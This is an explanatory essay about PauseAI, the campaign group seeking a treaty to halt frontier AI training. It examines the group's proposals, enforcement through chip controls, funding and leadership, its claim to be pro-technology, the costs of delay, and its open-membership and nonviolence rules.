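# PauseAI: its claim to be pro-technology and its open membership

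## What is PauseAI and what does it demand?

PauseAI is an international campaign group that wants governments to halt the development of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems at any given time. The software entrepreneur Joep Meindertsma founded it in the Dutch city of Utrecht in May 2023. Its volunteers hold protests and lobby politicians, and by mid-2026 it had national groups in more than fifteen countries. Its leaders say they are not against technology. They want a broad movement that appeals across the political mainstream, but they distance themselves from general hostility to AI and refuse to ally with groups they expect to foster violence.

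### From an open letter to a movement

The idea of a pause reached the wider public in March 2023, shortly after OpenAI released GPT-4, then its most capable language model. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation concerned with the dangers of powerful technologies, published an open letter titled *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. The letter called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It listed dangers including machine-made propaganda, the automation of jobs and a loss of human control over civilisation. More than 30,000 people signed it, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the businessman Elon Musk, but the laboratories went on training larger models. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, objected that the letter asked for too little and that the halt should be indefinite.

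Meindertsma had worried about AI since reading *Superintelligence*, a 2014 book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Two months after the letter, he put his job as head of a software firm on hold to organise people who shared the worry. The group's first public action, according to PauseAI's *About Us*, was a protest outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels. Only a handful of people took part, according to *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, a funding appeal that da Rui and Fournes, two of the group's current leaders, published in mid-2026. A year after the Brussels protest, PauseAI coordinated protests across thirteen countries ahead of an AI summit in Seoul. In February 2026, a march that it helped to organise in London drew about 300 people.

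### What would stop, and for how long

PauseAI asks governments for a treaty that would ban training the "most powerful" general-purpose models until developers have learned to make them safe and democratic institutions can control them.

It has put numbers on "most powerful". In October 2024 PauseAI (2024) drew the line at GPT-4, as the Future of Life Institute had done. In the version of February 2025, PauseAI (2025) no longer named GPT-4 and instead covered any general model that meets one of these tests:

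- It has more than 10^12 (a trillion) parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model.
- Its training takes more than 10^25 arithmetic operations.
- Its developers can expect it to score above 86% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across 57 subjects.

The new wording barely changed the threshold, since OpenAI had reported an MMLU score of 86.4% for GPT-4 in 2023. The leading models of 2026 far exceed that threshold. A treaty on these terms would stop companies from training successors to the models they now sell, unless they could guarantee safety, and would stop newcomers from training anything much better than a model from 2023. PauseAI did not ask companies to withdraw models already in use. It revised the proposal again in April 2026, and it is unclear whether PauseAI kept the three figures.

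In addition to the ban, PauseAI proposes a wider licensing rule, under which an international agency would have to approve every new training run above a certain size. PauseAI gave one billion parameters as an example. That is a thousandth of the trillion-parameter test, and people run models of that size on ordinary laptops. Licensing at this level would apply to far more than frontier AI, though most applicants might get approval without trouble.

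The ban exempts narrow systems, and PauseAI gives the example of image recognition for diagnosing cancer. But PauseAI defined a "general" model by the three tests above, two of which measure only scale, so a large enough medical model would count as general. A treaty would need a better definition to exempt narrow systems as PauseAI intends.

The pause has no fixed length. PauseAI used to call it "temporary" but dropped the word from its public statement in a September 2025 newsletter, because some readers took it as a prediction that the safety problem would soon be solved. Training could resume only when developers know how to make such systems safe and the systems are under democratic control. PauseAI concedes that the alignment problem, the task of making an AI system reliably do what people intend, may have no solution, in which case the ban would never end. The 2025 text contains no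 standard of proof for safety, although PauseAI warned against relying only on tests of finished models.

PauseAI's leaders have not always described the end point of the pause in the same way. In its March 2026 charter, PauseAI (2026) asked for a pause until binding international safety standards are in place, and said it does not want AI development to stop permanently. Governments can agree on standards by a set date, but they cannot schedule a solution to alignment. If weak standards came before that solution, the charter's condition would be met and the proposal's would not.

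### The treaty and how it would work

PauseAI wants a treaty because it expects that no company or country would stop for long while its rivals carry on. PauseAI's *Theory of Change* cites as precedents the international bans on blinding laser weapons and on CFCs, the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. The new agency would resemble the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. Its staff would track AI chips, monitor energy use, visit data centres and chip factories, and encourage whistleblowers.

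The case that such checks are feasible rests on the chip supply chain. Nvidia designs nearly all the chips that developers use for large training runs, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them, and TSMC depends on machines from the Dutch company ASML. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes using this bottleneck for a "Compute Pause Button", which would prevent dangerous training runs by restricting access to computing power. Meindertsma helped to work out the scheme. PauseAI also reasons that if any one of the three companies stopped supplying the industry, frontier training would stop everywhere, even without a diplomatic agreement. It therefore also favours lobbying these companies and the governments with leverage over them.

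Ordinary treaties take years to negotiate, and a single state can often block them. In 2025 PauseAI called for a faster process that would include both the United States and China and that no single country could veto. It did not explain how this process would bind either country if it refused. The April 2026 revision covers what happens once somebody has built a superhuman system and shown that it is safe. A large enough coalition of countries could still veto the system's release, or object to the instructions and values its makers had given it (PauseAI, 2026).

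PauseAI's position on whether a country should pause alone has hardened. In its 2025 proposal, it first called on individual countries, above all the United States, to act immediately, then acknowledged that none could be expected to hold out for long. By mid-2026, da Rui and Fournes described the demand as a binding treaty and "never a unilateral pause", in response to the common objection that the West would stop and China would win.

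Part of the proposal goes beyond training runs. PauseAI expects better hardware and algorithms to keep cutting the cost of training until somebody could build a dangerous system for a few thousand dollars, perhaps on a home computer, which inspectors could not police. It therefore suggests that governments consider limits on publishing more efficient training methods and on progress in computer hardware, including new kinds of chip and quantum computers. PauseAI kept both ideas in the 2026 revision. They are options for later, not part of the immediate demand, but they would restrict a good deal of computing research that has nothing to do with any one AI model.

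### Organisation, leaders and money

PauseAI grew out of a server on Discord, a group-chat platform, where the first recruits joined weekly calls. Individual volunteers then started groups in their own countries, handing out flyers or writing to politicians. Some of these groups became national chapters, but Discord is still the busiest part of the community. The network's legal body is a Dutch foundation established in February 2024, with charitable status and an unpaid board. According to PauseAI's *Legal Information*, the foundation's purpose is to mitigate "the most catastrophic risks of AI".

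PauseAI's size depends on who is counted as a member. An undated PauseAI roadmap reported more than 2,000 members on its Discord server, while the group's September 2025 newsletter gave a figure of just over 600 members. By mid-2026, about two hundred people a month were applying to volunteer. The chapters vary widely in strength. PauseAI France has more than a hundred paying members and its own paid staff. *One year of PauseAI UK* puts the UK chapter's running costs at about £100,000 a year, and the chapter relied on the international organisation for that money until mid-2026.

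Until December 2025, a group of around twenty people set PauseAI's direction, with a different subset at each meeting. A small paid executive team led by Maxime Fournes then replaced them. Fournes had worked for about ten years in deep learning, the technique behind current AI, and then spent two years as an unpaid full-time volunteer, mostly building the French chapter. Meindertsma moved to the chair of the board. The new team reorganised PauseAI as a federation, in which chapters run their own campaigns but use the name under a licence that the central organisation can revoke.

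Da Rui and Fournes leave writing the treaty and winning the technical argument mainly to policy organisations and experts. They think the cause lacks a body of voters whom politicians can see and count. Saskia Bricmont, a member of the European Parliament, told PauseAI's conference in Brussels that she agreed with the group but needed more public support. So members email their representatives, hold demonstrations and recruit people they know. Da Rui and Fournes write that the pause is a means of preventing catastrophe, and that they would back a better one if it appeared. They chose the pause partly because a movement needs a single clear demand.

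Geography is a weakness in this plan. PauseAI regards the United States and China as indispensable to any treaty, yet in mid-2026 it had no organised presence in Asia, and a legally separate organisation, PauseAI US, ran the American campaign. Holly Elmore founded and leads PauseAI US. In *Please vote for PauseAI US in the donation election*, she recalled working as an individual organiser before that, living on a grant and on private donations of roughly $400 to $10,000 each. PauseAI US raises its own funds, including a $200,000 grant listed in the Future of Life Institute's *PauseAI US* (2026). After Fournes took over, PauseAI's website still showed Elmore's organisation among its national chapters, although da Rui and Fournes stressed in mid-2026 that it has its own leaders and approach.

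PauseAI has operated on very little money. A 2025 grant from the Future of Life Institute allowed it to advertise four paid posts. Da Rui and Fournes put its total budget from 2023 to mid-2026 at under $600,000. When a reader compared PauseAI's reach with that of the Future of Life Institute, Fournes replied that the institute had spent $17 million in 2024 alone. PauseAI warned in its funding appeal that its money would last only until October 2026. It would need $300,000 a year to keep its executive team and basic operations going, and about $1 million to grow as planned.

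It is unclear whether PauseAI has found that money. Its French chapter was still campaigning after the deadline. On 6 November 2026, *Une marche pour arrêter la course l'IA va traverser Paris* (Boero, 2026) reported that the chapter had called for a march on 14 November from the American embassy to the Chinese one, in support of a treaty. But the French chapter funds itself, so the march is weak evidence about the finances of PauseAI as a whole.

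### Extinction and present-day harms

Existential risk, or x-risk, is the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. The people most worried about it in 2023 came largely from philosophy, technical alignment research and effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money and careers to where they do the most good. Their case concerned systems that nobody had yet built, so it rested on argument and on the speed of recent progress. Other critics focused on present-day harms that people attribute to AI, such as lost work, copied art, deepfakes, surveillance, and data centres' use of electricity and water. Many of these AI ethics activists had a background in civil rights, labour organising or the study of biased algorithms. They could point to people who had already suffered, and they wanted laws that would immediately bind the companies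 responsible.

These differences did not have to make the two groups opponents, but both were competing for the attention of the same journalists and legislators. Many AI ethics activists thought that talk of extinction drew scrutiny away from what companies were already doing, and flattered those companies by treating their products as almost all-powerful. People who feared extinction replied that fairer algorithms would help no one if AI killed everybody. The open letter of March 2023 made the dispute public. Although the institute had listed propaganda and job losses among the dangers, critics including Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist known for her work on bias in AI, accused it of promoting a science-fiction future at the expense of current problems. Meindertsma started PauseAI weeks later because he feared extinction, but the group's later proposal also included a ban on training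 AI on copyrighted material. PauseAI argued that this ban would help with copyright and inequality as well as slow the race to superintelligence.

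## In what sense is PauseAI pro-technology?

According to PauseAI's *FAQ*, most of its members consider themselves techno-optimists, although its proposals to halt frontier AI and forbid training on copyrighted work can make it seem opposed to technology. Many members work on AI or love gadgets, and they found it hard to accept that AI might be an existential risk because they had been excited about what it could do for humanity. PauseAI also denies that it wants to ban all AI, and expects almost all existing AI and most future models to remain legal under its proposal.

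The passage about techno-optimists matches, word for word, an early version of PauseAI's *FAQ* from when the group had almost no funding. By April 2026, however, PauseAI had changed its description of the proposed ban from "AI systems more powerful than GPT-4" to "more powerful general AI systems". The new wording makes the exemption for narrow systems explicit but leaves unclear what the banned systems must be more powerful than. It is also more consistent with the promise about existing AI, since readers of the old text could reasonably have wondered whether PauseAI wanted to outlaw today's leading models.

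PauseAI tells members on its values page that "Using AI is ok", though this covers only uses that advance the group's goals. Its volunteers use AI models to translate the website and improve its code, and the group wants to avoid "purity spirals", in which members compete to reject AI most completely. PauseAI's guide for volunteers, *Communication Strategy*, allows AI for research and for developing ideas. It forbids publishing AI-generated images and videos because critics could call PauseAI hypocritical, "even if we are not anti-AI".

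People can run a PauseAI chapter without sharing this outlook. PauseAI's *Core Positions*, ten statements that every chapter must adopt, cover the power of AI, the speed of its progress and the difficulty of alignment, but not the merits of technology in general. According to the communication guide for volunteers, PauseAI has no opinions on matters outside AI. PauseAI's leaders describe the group as pro-technology, but they have never made that a policy.

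Calling PauseAI pro-technology could mean that its members like technology, that its policy restricts only one kind of technology, or that a pause would be a form of progress. Someone could accept any one of these claims and reject the others.

### Do the members like technology?

PauseAI's leaders work in technology, or did for most of their careers. The podcast Clearer Thinking introduced Meindertsma as a database engineer who had co-founded Argu, an open-source platform for involving people in political decisions, and who was developing a standard for exchanging data. According to PauseAI's *Meet our new CEO, Maxime Fournes*, Fournes grew alarmed about his own field after OpenAI released GPT-3.5 in 2022, took a sabbatical to think about the risks, and joined PauseAI in November 2023.

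Joseph Miller, who directs PauseAI UK, still works in the field. He is a doctoral student at Oxford in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what happens inside a model when it carries out a task. Before that he was a research engineer at FAR.AI, an AI safety organisation, whose staff page *Joseph Miller* lists two of his papers. In one, the researchers beat KataGo, a Go program stronger than any human, by luring it into blunders instead of playing Go well. In the other, they found that the scores used to check explanations of a model's inner workings depend partly on the researchers' choice of method. Both results are relevant to PauseAI's case because they give specific reasons to doubt that anyone can yet certify a very capable system as safe. ML Anthology, an index of machine learning papers, lists further work by Miller at a major conference in 2026.

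PauseAI deliberately draws attention to such careers. On its values page, it reasons that people often dismiss its concerns as crazy, so members must be "extra careful to not look crazy" and should emphasise how many of them have technical backgrounds. After attacks on OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and his home in 2026, PauseAI stressed in *Respectful dialogue will create the conditions for an AI pause* that its chief executive and many of its staff and volunteers had spent years in the industry before abandoning it.

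Fournes's background as a machine learning engineer matters because PauseAI warns of an event that has never happened. Most listeners cannot check the technical argument, so they have to judge the speaker. An engineer is harder to dismiss as someone who fears what he does not understand, and one who has given up a well-paid career is hard to accuse of seeking profit. Fournes has described AI companies as trying to build "a God-like entity that will basically most likely kill everyone". Listeners may be more willing to discuss that claim with an engineer than with a stranger holding a placard.

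That authority has limits, though. Knowing how neural networks work does not make anyone an expert on treaties, or on how much medicine and economic growth a pause would forgo. Fournes also spent part of his career in quantitative finance, which gives no special insight into what frontier laboratories are doing. And people with excellent credentials disagree about the danger. According to PauseAI's own figures, AI researchers in general put the chance of a very bad outcome, such as extinction, at around 14% on average, with a median of 5%. The group uses the average when it compares AI to an aeroplane whose engineers expect a 14% chance of a crash. Half of those researchers gave 5% or less, though a 5% chance of a crash would still deter most passengers.

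Evidence about ordinary members is much thinner. PauseAI cites no survey for its statement that most of them are techno-optimists, and the leaders' careers are a poor guide to the views of its several thousand supporters. In a comment on *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement*, a founding director of PauseAI Australia mentioned being "a maths teacher with no connections". Clémence Peyrot, who took over the French chapter from Fournes, had been a campaign manager at an animal advocacy group. Da Rui and Fournes mention volunteers who work in law and risk management. These jobs don't show whether the people who held them like or dislike technology.

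PauseAI's claim that most of its members are techno-optimists may well have been true of the early volunteers who gathered on Discord, but recruitment is probably making it less accurate. In its communication guide, PauseAI names "normal people", students and trade unions among the audiences it wants to reach. The guide also puts "AI geeks" on a short list of people not worth much time, because they have probably heard the arguments already. If PauseAI succeeds in recruiting the audiences it wants, technologists will make up a shrinking share of its members.

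Outsiders tend to classify the group by its demands rather than its members' tastes. *Fortune* used the phrase "anti-AI groups" in the headline of an article by Goldman (2026), *Pause AI and Stop AI*. *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*, a letter from the online teaching company DeepLearning.AI, similarly describes an "anti-AI coalition" searching for arguments to slow AI down, though it expresses respect for people who sincerely fear extinction.

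### Does the policy restrict only one kind of technology?

In Shaastra's *Pause before you leap* (2026), an article in a science magazine from the Indian university IIT Madras, PauseAI's head of strategy Matilda da Rui acknowledged that AI can improve medical care, assist scientific discovery and ease drudgery. She said PauseAI wants to prevent the development and deployment of highly capable general-purpose systems until people can control them safely, but is not completely against AI.

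She is less enthusiastic about technology than the gadget lovers the FAQ describes. She told the magazine that technology is not neutral, because people with resources and power develop it and it can strengthen their position. Simone Robutti of the Tech Workers Coalition, who opposes the way companies impose AI on their staff, said in the same article that "we are not techno-pessimistic" and called for democratic accountability. Critics of present-day AI can evidently describe themselves much as PauseAI does.

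PauseAI's promise holds up well if one counts AI systems, because most are small and specialised, such as spam filters or programs that read medical scans, and fall far below any threshold the group has proposed. The group also says nothing about vaccines, nuclear reactors or spacecraft. But frontier AI is the centre of the industry in terms of money and public attention. PauseAI writes in *Pausing AI development might go wrong. How to mitigate the risks?* that it wants to restrict models that can manipulate people, plan strategically or write code. Writing code is one of the main things businesses now pay AI to do.

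PauseAI says in the same text that it never defined the "narrow" AI it means to spare because developers would have a strong incentive to stretch the word to cover their own products. It chose a limit on size instead. The worry about enforcement is sensible, but a size limit leaves the developers of a very large medical model dependent on a regulator's goodwill.

The ban would also stop many systems that PauseAI does not expect to be catastrophic. PauseAI considers current models no existential threat and thinks that most of the next ones will probably not be either, but nobody knows in advance which model will be the dangerous one. It therefore borrows the computer scientist Stuart Russell's rule that when a deadline is uncertain, one should act as if it were the earliest plausible one. An early pause would also leave a margin for imperfect enforcement and sudden improvements in algorithms,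 though people would have to do without the useful products that fell within that margin.

The boundary PauseAI draws might move. The group concedes that better training methods could make models below the threshold dangerous, which would be a reason to lower it. PauseAI is also inconsistent about hardware. In its formal proposal, it leaves limits on faster chips for governments to consider later, but in its reply to critics it "supports a pause on relevant compute improvements".

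PauseAI's suggestion to limit the publication of algorithms goes further. In its October 2024 proposal, PauseAI wrote that governments could suppress them with methods like those they use against illegal pornography. Its example of a publication that led to a sudden jump in capability was the Transformer, the 2017 design behind almost all current language models. Google researchers first built the Transformer for machine translation, and PauseAI's volunteers now use AI for translation on their website. A censor in 2017 would have had great difficulty separating the dangerous applications from the useful ones, because both depend on the same idea. The claim to restrict only one kind of technology therefore holds for PauseAI's immediate demand, but not for its later options.

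### Would a pause itself be progress?

*Pausing AI is Progress* (De Simone and Elmore, 2024) makes the fullest argument for this claim. It appeared in PauseAI's newsletter and then on the Effective Altruism Forum on 16 July 2024, when Felix De Simone was organising director of Elmore's PauseAI US. PauseAI has since cut ties with PauseAI US, according to the title of a LessWrong thread, *PauseAI has officially disendorsed PauseAI US*, so the essay is best read as De Simone and Elmore's own view.

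De Simone and Elmore begin with the Boeing 737 MAX that lost a door panel in flight. The aircraft was recent and very complex, but few passengers would consider the accident progress. They argue that people want technology to become safer, more reliable and more accessible, and that reaching the market quickly is a poor measure of this. Companies racing each other to build superhuman AI cannot take the time to build it properly. During a pause there would be no new frontier models, but researchers could keep learning how to make them safe, and the public could decide what it wanted from them.

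De Simone and Elmore then make two criticisms of accelerationists, people who want AI development to go as fast as possible. The first is that accelerationists lump AI together with technologies like the steam engine, the internet and the smartphone, which did some harm but left humanity better off. Every earlier technology extended human hands and brains and had no aims of its own, whereas a superintelligent system might pursue goals that conflict with ours and outplan us. De Simone and Elmore think nuclear weapons are a closer comparison, and the arrival of *Homo sapiens* in Ice Age Europe, as seen by a Neanderthal, is closer still.

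Second, De Simone and Elmore argue that accelerationists consider only past technologies that succeeded, and infer from them that future ones will be safe and effective. They call this hindsight bias, though the more usual name is survivorship bias. Someone who studied only the firms that still exist would similarly conclude that firms rarely fail.

Both charges weaken a bad argument for speed. If superintelligence differs from earlier inventions in having goals, we can learn little about it from the history of the steam engine. But showing that the comparison fails doesn't show that AI is dangerous, and De Simone and Elmore make the crucial step conditional: "If experts in the field are right", superintelligence may be a different kind of thing. An accelerationist who doubts those experts can accept everything else. The charge of selective memory also applies in both directions, because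 people can see the harm a technology did but can't identify the patients a cancelled one would have cured.

Critics of the pause could also use the aeroplane comparison. Aviation became safe largely because engineers flew aircraft, investigated the crashes and corrected the designs, and critics could say that AI needs the same cycle of use and repair. De Simone and Elmore could reply that this cycle requires survivable failures, and a loss of control over superintelligence might not be one. The dispute then depends on how likely that loss of control is, which defining "progress" cannot settle.

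They also ask for much more than safety. They warn that even a superintelligence that reliably served human interests might make so many decisions for people that humans became "a domesticated species". Before development resumes, they want trustworthy institutions, plans for mass unemployment, protection against control by a few companies or a single country, and broad consent, perhaps through a global referendum. They draw on the philosopher Toby Ord's proposal for a "Long Reflection", in which humanity, once out of immediate danger, would take time to consider its ultimate values. Some of these conditions are political or cultural and have no technical test. If progress means meeting all of them, a pause could count as progress for a very long time without producing anything most people would recognise as technology.

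### The cost of delay

One reader of the essay on the Effective Altruism Forum rejected its opening premise. This reader wanted an aeroplane, first of all, to get somewhere fast, and thought a plane that was 20% safer but took twice as long would be worse. The reader also argued that a great many more people would have died if the covid vaccine had gone through ten more years of safety tests, and that if advanced AI could cure diseases of ageing and end poverty, a pause would prolong disasters that are already happening. The reader concluded that delay does great harm and that supporters of a pause should say what they expect to gain from it, but did not conclude that delay is always wrong.

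The disagreement depends largely on how many deaths advanced AI would prevent and how much a pause would reduce the risk of extinction. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI would have prevented one in ten of those deaths, a ten-year pause would mean 60 million more deaths. With a world population of about eight billion, lowering the chance of extinction by one percentage point would save 80 million lives on average. On these rough assumptions, which are invented but not absurd, the pause is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by more than 0.75 percentage points. That threshold would be far higher for someone who thinks AI would prevent most deaths within a few years, and far lower for someone who also counts future generations.

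The calculation also depends on which systems would produce the cures. PauseAI would not restrict specialised medical AI, so a pause would delay few cures if such systems can develop most of them. But the breakthroughs may need general systems that can read a whole scientific literature and plan experiments, in which case a pause would delay many.

PauseAI accepts the objection in principle. It writes that the risks of AI must be balanced against the downsides of pausing, and that pausing too early would sacrifice benefits. But it thinks the chance of catastrophe is already large enough to justify a pause. PauseAI's *AI Risks and Pause Counterarguments* has only a few sentences in reply to people who stress AI's benefits. It says that AI could be very beneficial or quite problematic, and that with more time we could learn to develop it safely. This reply acknowledges the benefits but doesn't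 estimate what would be lost by delaying them.

Anton Leicht, in *Press Play To Continue*, adds that after a pause the world might not be able to resume AI development from where it stopped. Leicht, who works on international AI policy, thinks the current conditions for AI development are unusually good: several private companies compete at the frontier, democracies control most of the supply chain, and the need for huge data centres keeps progress slow enough to watch. Leicht argues that a pause would put these conditions at risk. In an exchange recorded in *Contra Leicht on AI Pauses*, a critic replied that a pause would give people time to improve the situation. Leicht partly agreed, but doubted that the companies and investors behind today's AI would survive one. Existing chips could keep running current models, but the money for new ones might go elsewhere, perhaps to countries with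 less democratic oversight. PauseAI answers that a treaty would bind those countries too. Leicht thinks such a treaty would be so hard to negotiate that politicians would pass a national moratorium first and leave the treaty for later.

### Controlling the chips

A pause also needs enforcement, and for many people who like technology this is the most troubling part. PauseAI proposes tracking AI chips and having the countries that control the chip supply withhold chips from governments that refuse to cooperate. It thinks economic sanctions may be enough against a state that breaks the treaty, but does not rule out military intervention in extreme cases.

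Some of these controls already exist. When PauseAI called a protest in Amsterdam for 13 December 2025, it pointed out that ASML already blocks some exports on national security grounds and has built remote shutdown into its equipment. The protesters demanded that ASML sell only to customers who commit to a moratorium on superintelligence and let an independent Dutch regulator check on them. Applying such checks to a handful of chip factories and giant data centres would modestly extend the controls governments apply today.

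A long pause would require stricter controls over time. PauseAI quotes a calculation by Nora Belrose, a critic of pausing, that the computing power available for a given price doubles every two and a half years. At that rate, the same money buys 16 times as much after ten years and 256 times as much after twenty. This would bring forbidden training within reach of smaller organisations and let whoever resumed after the pause make a sudden and dangerous leap. PauseAI wants to hold back hardware as well because it takes the risk of such a leap seriously. It expects that groups without state backing could not secretly gather the resources for forbidden training until at least a decade after large companies could. After that, inspectors would have to watch many more buildings, or governments would have to keep chips from improving.

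Leicht warns that if America paused alone, the consequences for its citizens' rights and liberties would be "unconscionable", a point he credits to the policy writer Dean Ball. PauseAI wants a treaty rather than a unilateral pause. But a treaty would still require every signatory to inspect and punish people at home, so it would burden civil liberties in all of those countries. How heavy that burden became would depend mostly on how long the pause lasted.

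### Would it ever end?

PauseAI takes this worry from Nick Bostrom, the philosopher whose book first alarmed Meindertsma. Bostrom feared that public concern might go too far and make all AI development taboo. Humanity would then lose both the benefits of AI and any help it could give against other dangers. PauseAI replies that clear conditions for restarting development and a ban limited to the largest general models would prevent this.

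The conditions make an early restart unlikely. Every PauseAI chapter must affirm that alignment will very likely not be solved within the next decade, which implies that a pause starting tomorrow would last more than ten years. Da Rui and Fournes cite the moratorium on human cloning as an earlier case of international restraint. That precedent suggests that the world can stop a technology, but it gives much less reason to hope that AI development would resume.

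Much therefore depends on how much safety PauseAI would require. Its FAQ calls for "provably safe AI", a standard that no aircraft or medicine has ever had to meet. In its replies to critics, PauseAI also mentions a good enough consensus among people that they know how to build aligned systems, however powerful. Given the benefits of AI, Miller would accept a risk of extinction of about 1 in 10,000 for each new generation of model. With eight billion people alive, that is an expected 800,000 deaths per generation of model, so he is clearly willing to accept some risk for the sake of technology. Developers might one day satisfy Miller with strong evidence, but the ban could be permanent if PauseAI literally requires proof.

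PauseAI has two ideas for avoiding that outcome. The international agency could approve selected training runs, so that researchers could learn from larger systems whose safety they could assure. PauseAI also suggests that people could try to increase their own intelligence with other technologies if alignment still made too little progress.

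## Who can join PauseAI, and on what terms?

Anyone who wants to halt frontier AI can join PauseAI, whatever their reason. On its values page, PauseAI calls this "Diversity in risks, uniformity in desires" and lists existential risk, cybersecurity and damage to democracy as examples of concerns members might have. The term "big-tent policy" is a description of this rule, not the name of a PauseAI document.

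In practice, PauseAI is stricter about who speaks for it than about who joins. A new member does not have to believe that AI could kill everyone, but a chapter must be able to argue that it might.

All members must want a pause, but they can disagree about when it should end, depending on why they want one. An illustrator might be satisfied once companies paid for the pictures they train on, while someone who fears extinction would want to wait until alignment is solved. PauseAI's own conditions for ending a pause, safety and democratic control, are closer to the second view.

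### Whom the rule brings in

Holly Elmore described this mixture of people in detail when a sceptic asked how she planned to appeal to people like them. The sceptic doubted that AI would cause extinction or transform the world soon, but worried about misinformation, plagiarism, lost jobs and the effect on the climate. Elmore replied that PauseAI US was a coalition of people who wanted to pause frontier training for any reason. She said that it already included:

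- people who fear extinction
- artists worried about copyright and their jobs
- members of the American actors' union SAG-AFTRA who want to protect their digital likenesses
- diplomats concerned about equality between rich and poor countries
- climate activists and campaigners against deepfakes
- people who do not want AI to take away meaningful human choice

She called the feud between AI ethics and x-risk "silly", because holding back more powerful models would help with both.

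Elmore was speaking only for PauseAI US. She gave no numbers, so her list could describe a few individuals or large groups. She added that she and most leaders of the various PauseAI organisations worried most about extinction, so the variety she described was mainly among supporters.

On another occasion Elmore went further and welcomed people who distrust AI companies or simply don't want their lives transformed, even if others find that irrational. She said effective altruists would consider these the wrong reasons to join. Elmore had come to the work through effective altruism, but she wanted some distance between that community and a movement open to everyone.

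The international leadership has the same ambition. WIRED reported in May 2024 that PauseAI wanted to be a "broad church", and da Rui and Fournes used that phrase again in 2026. They hope to reach critical mass within two to three years and think this requires breadth. They think people will unite around the message that a handful of companies, caught in a race, threaten humanity's freedom to decide its own future. Someone can agree with that without holding any particular view about extinction.

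The protest that WIRED covered did not draw a very broad group. According to the extract in Slashdot's *How Do You Protest AI Development?*, about 20 people, mostly young men, gathered outside the British technology ministry. They first chanted for "Safe AI", but hesitated over when they wanted it and switched to demanding a pause "now".

But one person can have several worries. Gordon (2024) interviewed people at the same protest for *Why Protesters Around the World Are Demanding a Pause on AI Development*. Tara Steele, a freelance writer, said that demand for freelance work had fallen dramatically since ChatGPT appeared, which made her sad because she loved writing. But she was protesting mainly because she feared that future models would be far more dangerous. Gideon Futerman, an Oxford undergraduate, told the crowd that AI companies had treated workers badly and stolen other people's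 work, which proved they could not be trusted.

Steele and Futerman could worry about both present-day and future harms. Steele had personally experienced present-day harms but feared future ones more, while Futerman distrusted the companies in general because of their past conduct. A movement of such people would be easier to hold together than an alliance of separate camps. But two people at a small protest are weak evidence that most supporters are like this, and unlike Elmore's questioner, neither of them dismissed the risk of extinction.

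A 2024 draft of PauseAI's website also listed an Artist Team that worked mostly on visual projects, "without using AI art". Joint events can include a wider range of opinion. At the London march in February 2026, the guest speaker Rachael Kent, a digital economy lecturer, hardly mentioned AI and spoke instead about holding technology monopolies to account, according to Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’*. Because she was a guest rather than a member, her presence is little evidence of who joins PauseAI.

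PauseAI addresses its joining page to scientists, parents, students, workers and community leaders, but in its guidance on setting up national groups it suggested looking for recruits among people in effective altruism and AI safety. That is a sensible way to find the first few volunteers, since people in those fields already know the arguments and may need little persuading. It also makes it likely that the people who build a chapter will share the founders' priorities, even if later recruits do not.

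### From newcomer to volunteer

According to PauseAI's growth strategy, people become members by filling in a form that asks where they are from and how they can help. PauseAI then invites them to its Discord server, where volunteers welcome them and try to match them with a team. Members who join a team, commit some time and sign an agreement formally become volunteers. They can then have a PauseAI email address and appear on the website.

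PauseAI tells its members to let people join "even if your opinions differ from theirs". It also advises them not to push away other organisations that don't share all of PauseAI's ideas. Supporters can spend as little as five minutes sharing posts, or work on strategy five days a week.

It is less clear what ordinary members have to sign. Da Rui and Fournes write that every member signs a code of conduct, but the growth strategy mentions only a form for members and an agreement for volunteers. PauseAI may have changed its procedure, or da Rui and Fournes may use "member" more narrowly.

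PauseAI's code of conduct covers behaviour, not beliefs about AI, and applies to the whole community, both at events and online. It forbids harassment, threats, demeaning remarks and publishing private information, and asks people to criticise ideas rather than each other. Penalties range from an informal reminder to a permanent ban. A member who argued on PauseAI's server that extinction is very unlikely would not be breaking any of these rules.

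PauseAI has a stricter code for protesters, which asks each participant to pledge to obey the law and avoid violence, including verbal aggression. They must also welcome people with different backgrounds and perspectives, and avoid actions or statements that may undermine the movement's message or reputation. These terms would probably allow a placard about stolen artwork, but not one describing extinction as a distraction from stolen artwork.

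PauseAI does not pressure members who fear extinction to tone down their views. Its *Communication Strategy* rejects "tactical self-censorship", the practice of hiding how worried one is in order to seem credible. People with other worries are welcome to join, but they cannot expect the group to keep quiet about extinction for their sake.

### Violence, law-breaking and party politics

PauseAI does not accept people who are prepared to break the law to stop frontier AI, even though they share its goal. Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter were involved in PauseAI before they founded Stop AI, a more confrontational group, in 2024. Elmore told Goldman that she "kicked them out" because they were pushing for illegal civil disobedience.

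This limit is stricter than nonviolence, since blocking a doorway or climbing a bridge can be peaceful but illegal. Reichstadter had climbed a bridge to protest against the loss of abortion rights. Da Rui and Fournes accept that a wider movement may need rebels who force an issue onto the agenda, but they don't want PauseAI to take that role because they think the group would lose credibility with the mainstream. PauseAI therefore turns away some committed activists in the hope of attracting many more cautious ones.

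An open organisation cannot control everyone who associates with it. In April 2026, after somebody tried to firebomb Sam Altman's home, reporters found that the man accused of the attack had used PauseAI's Discord server. PauseAI told Goldman that the man had joined the server two years earlier and posted 34 messages, none containing an explicit call to violence, and that he had never been a member of PauseAI. Elmore pointed out that the server was public and separate from the channels her own organisation used, and said that PauseAI vetted its volunteers.

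PauseAI's procedures do distinguish between server users and members, but vetting volunteers does little about people who never try to volunteer. One of the accused man's messages read, "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act." Many peaceful campaigners could have written the same thing, so a moderator would have had little reason to remove him.

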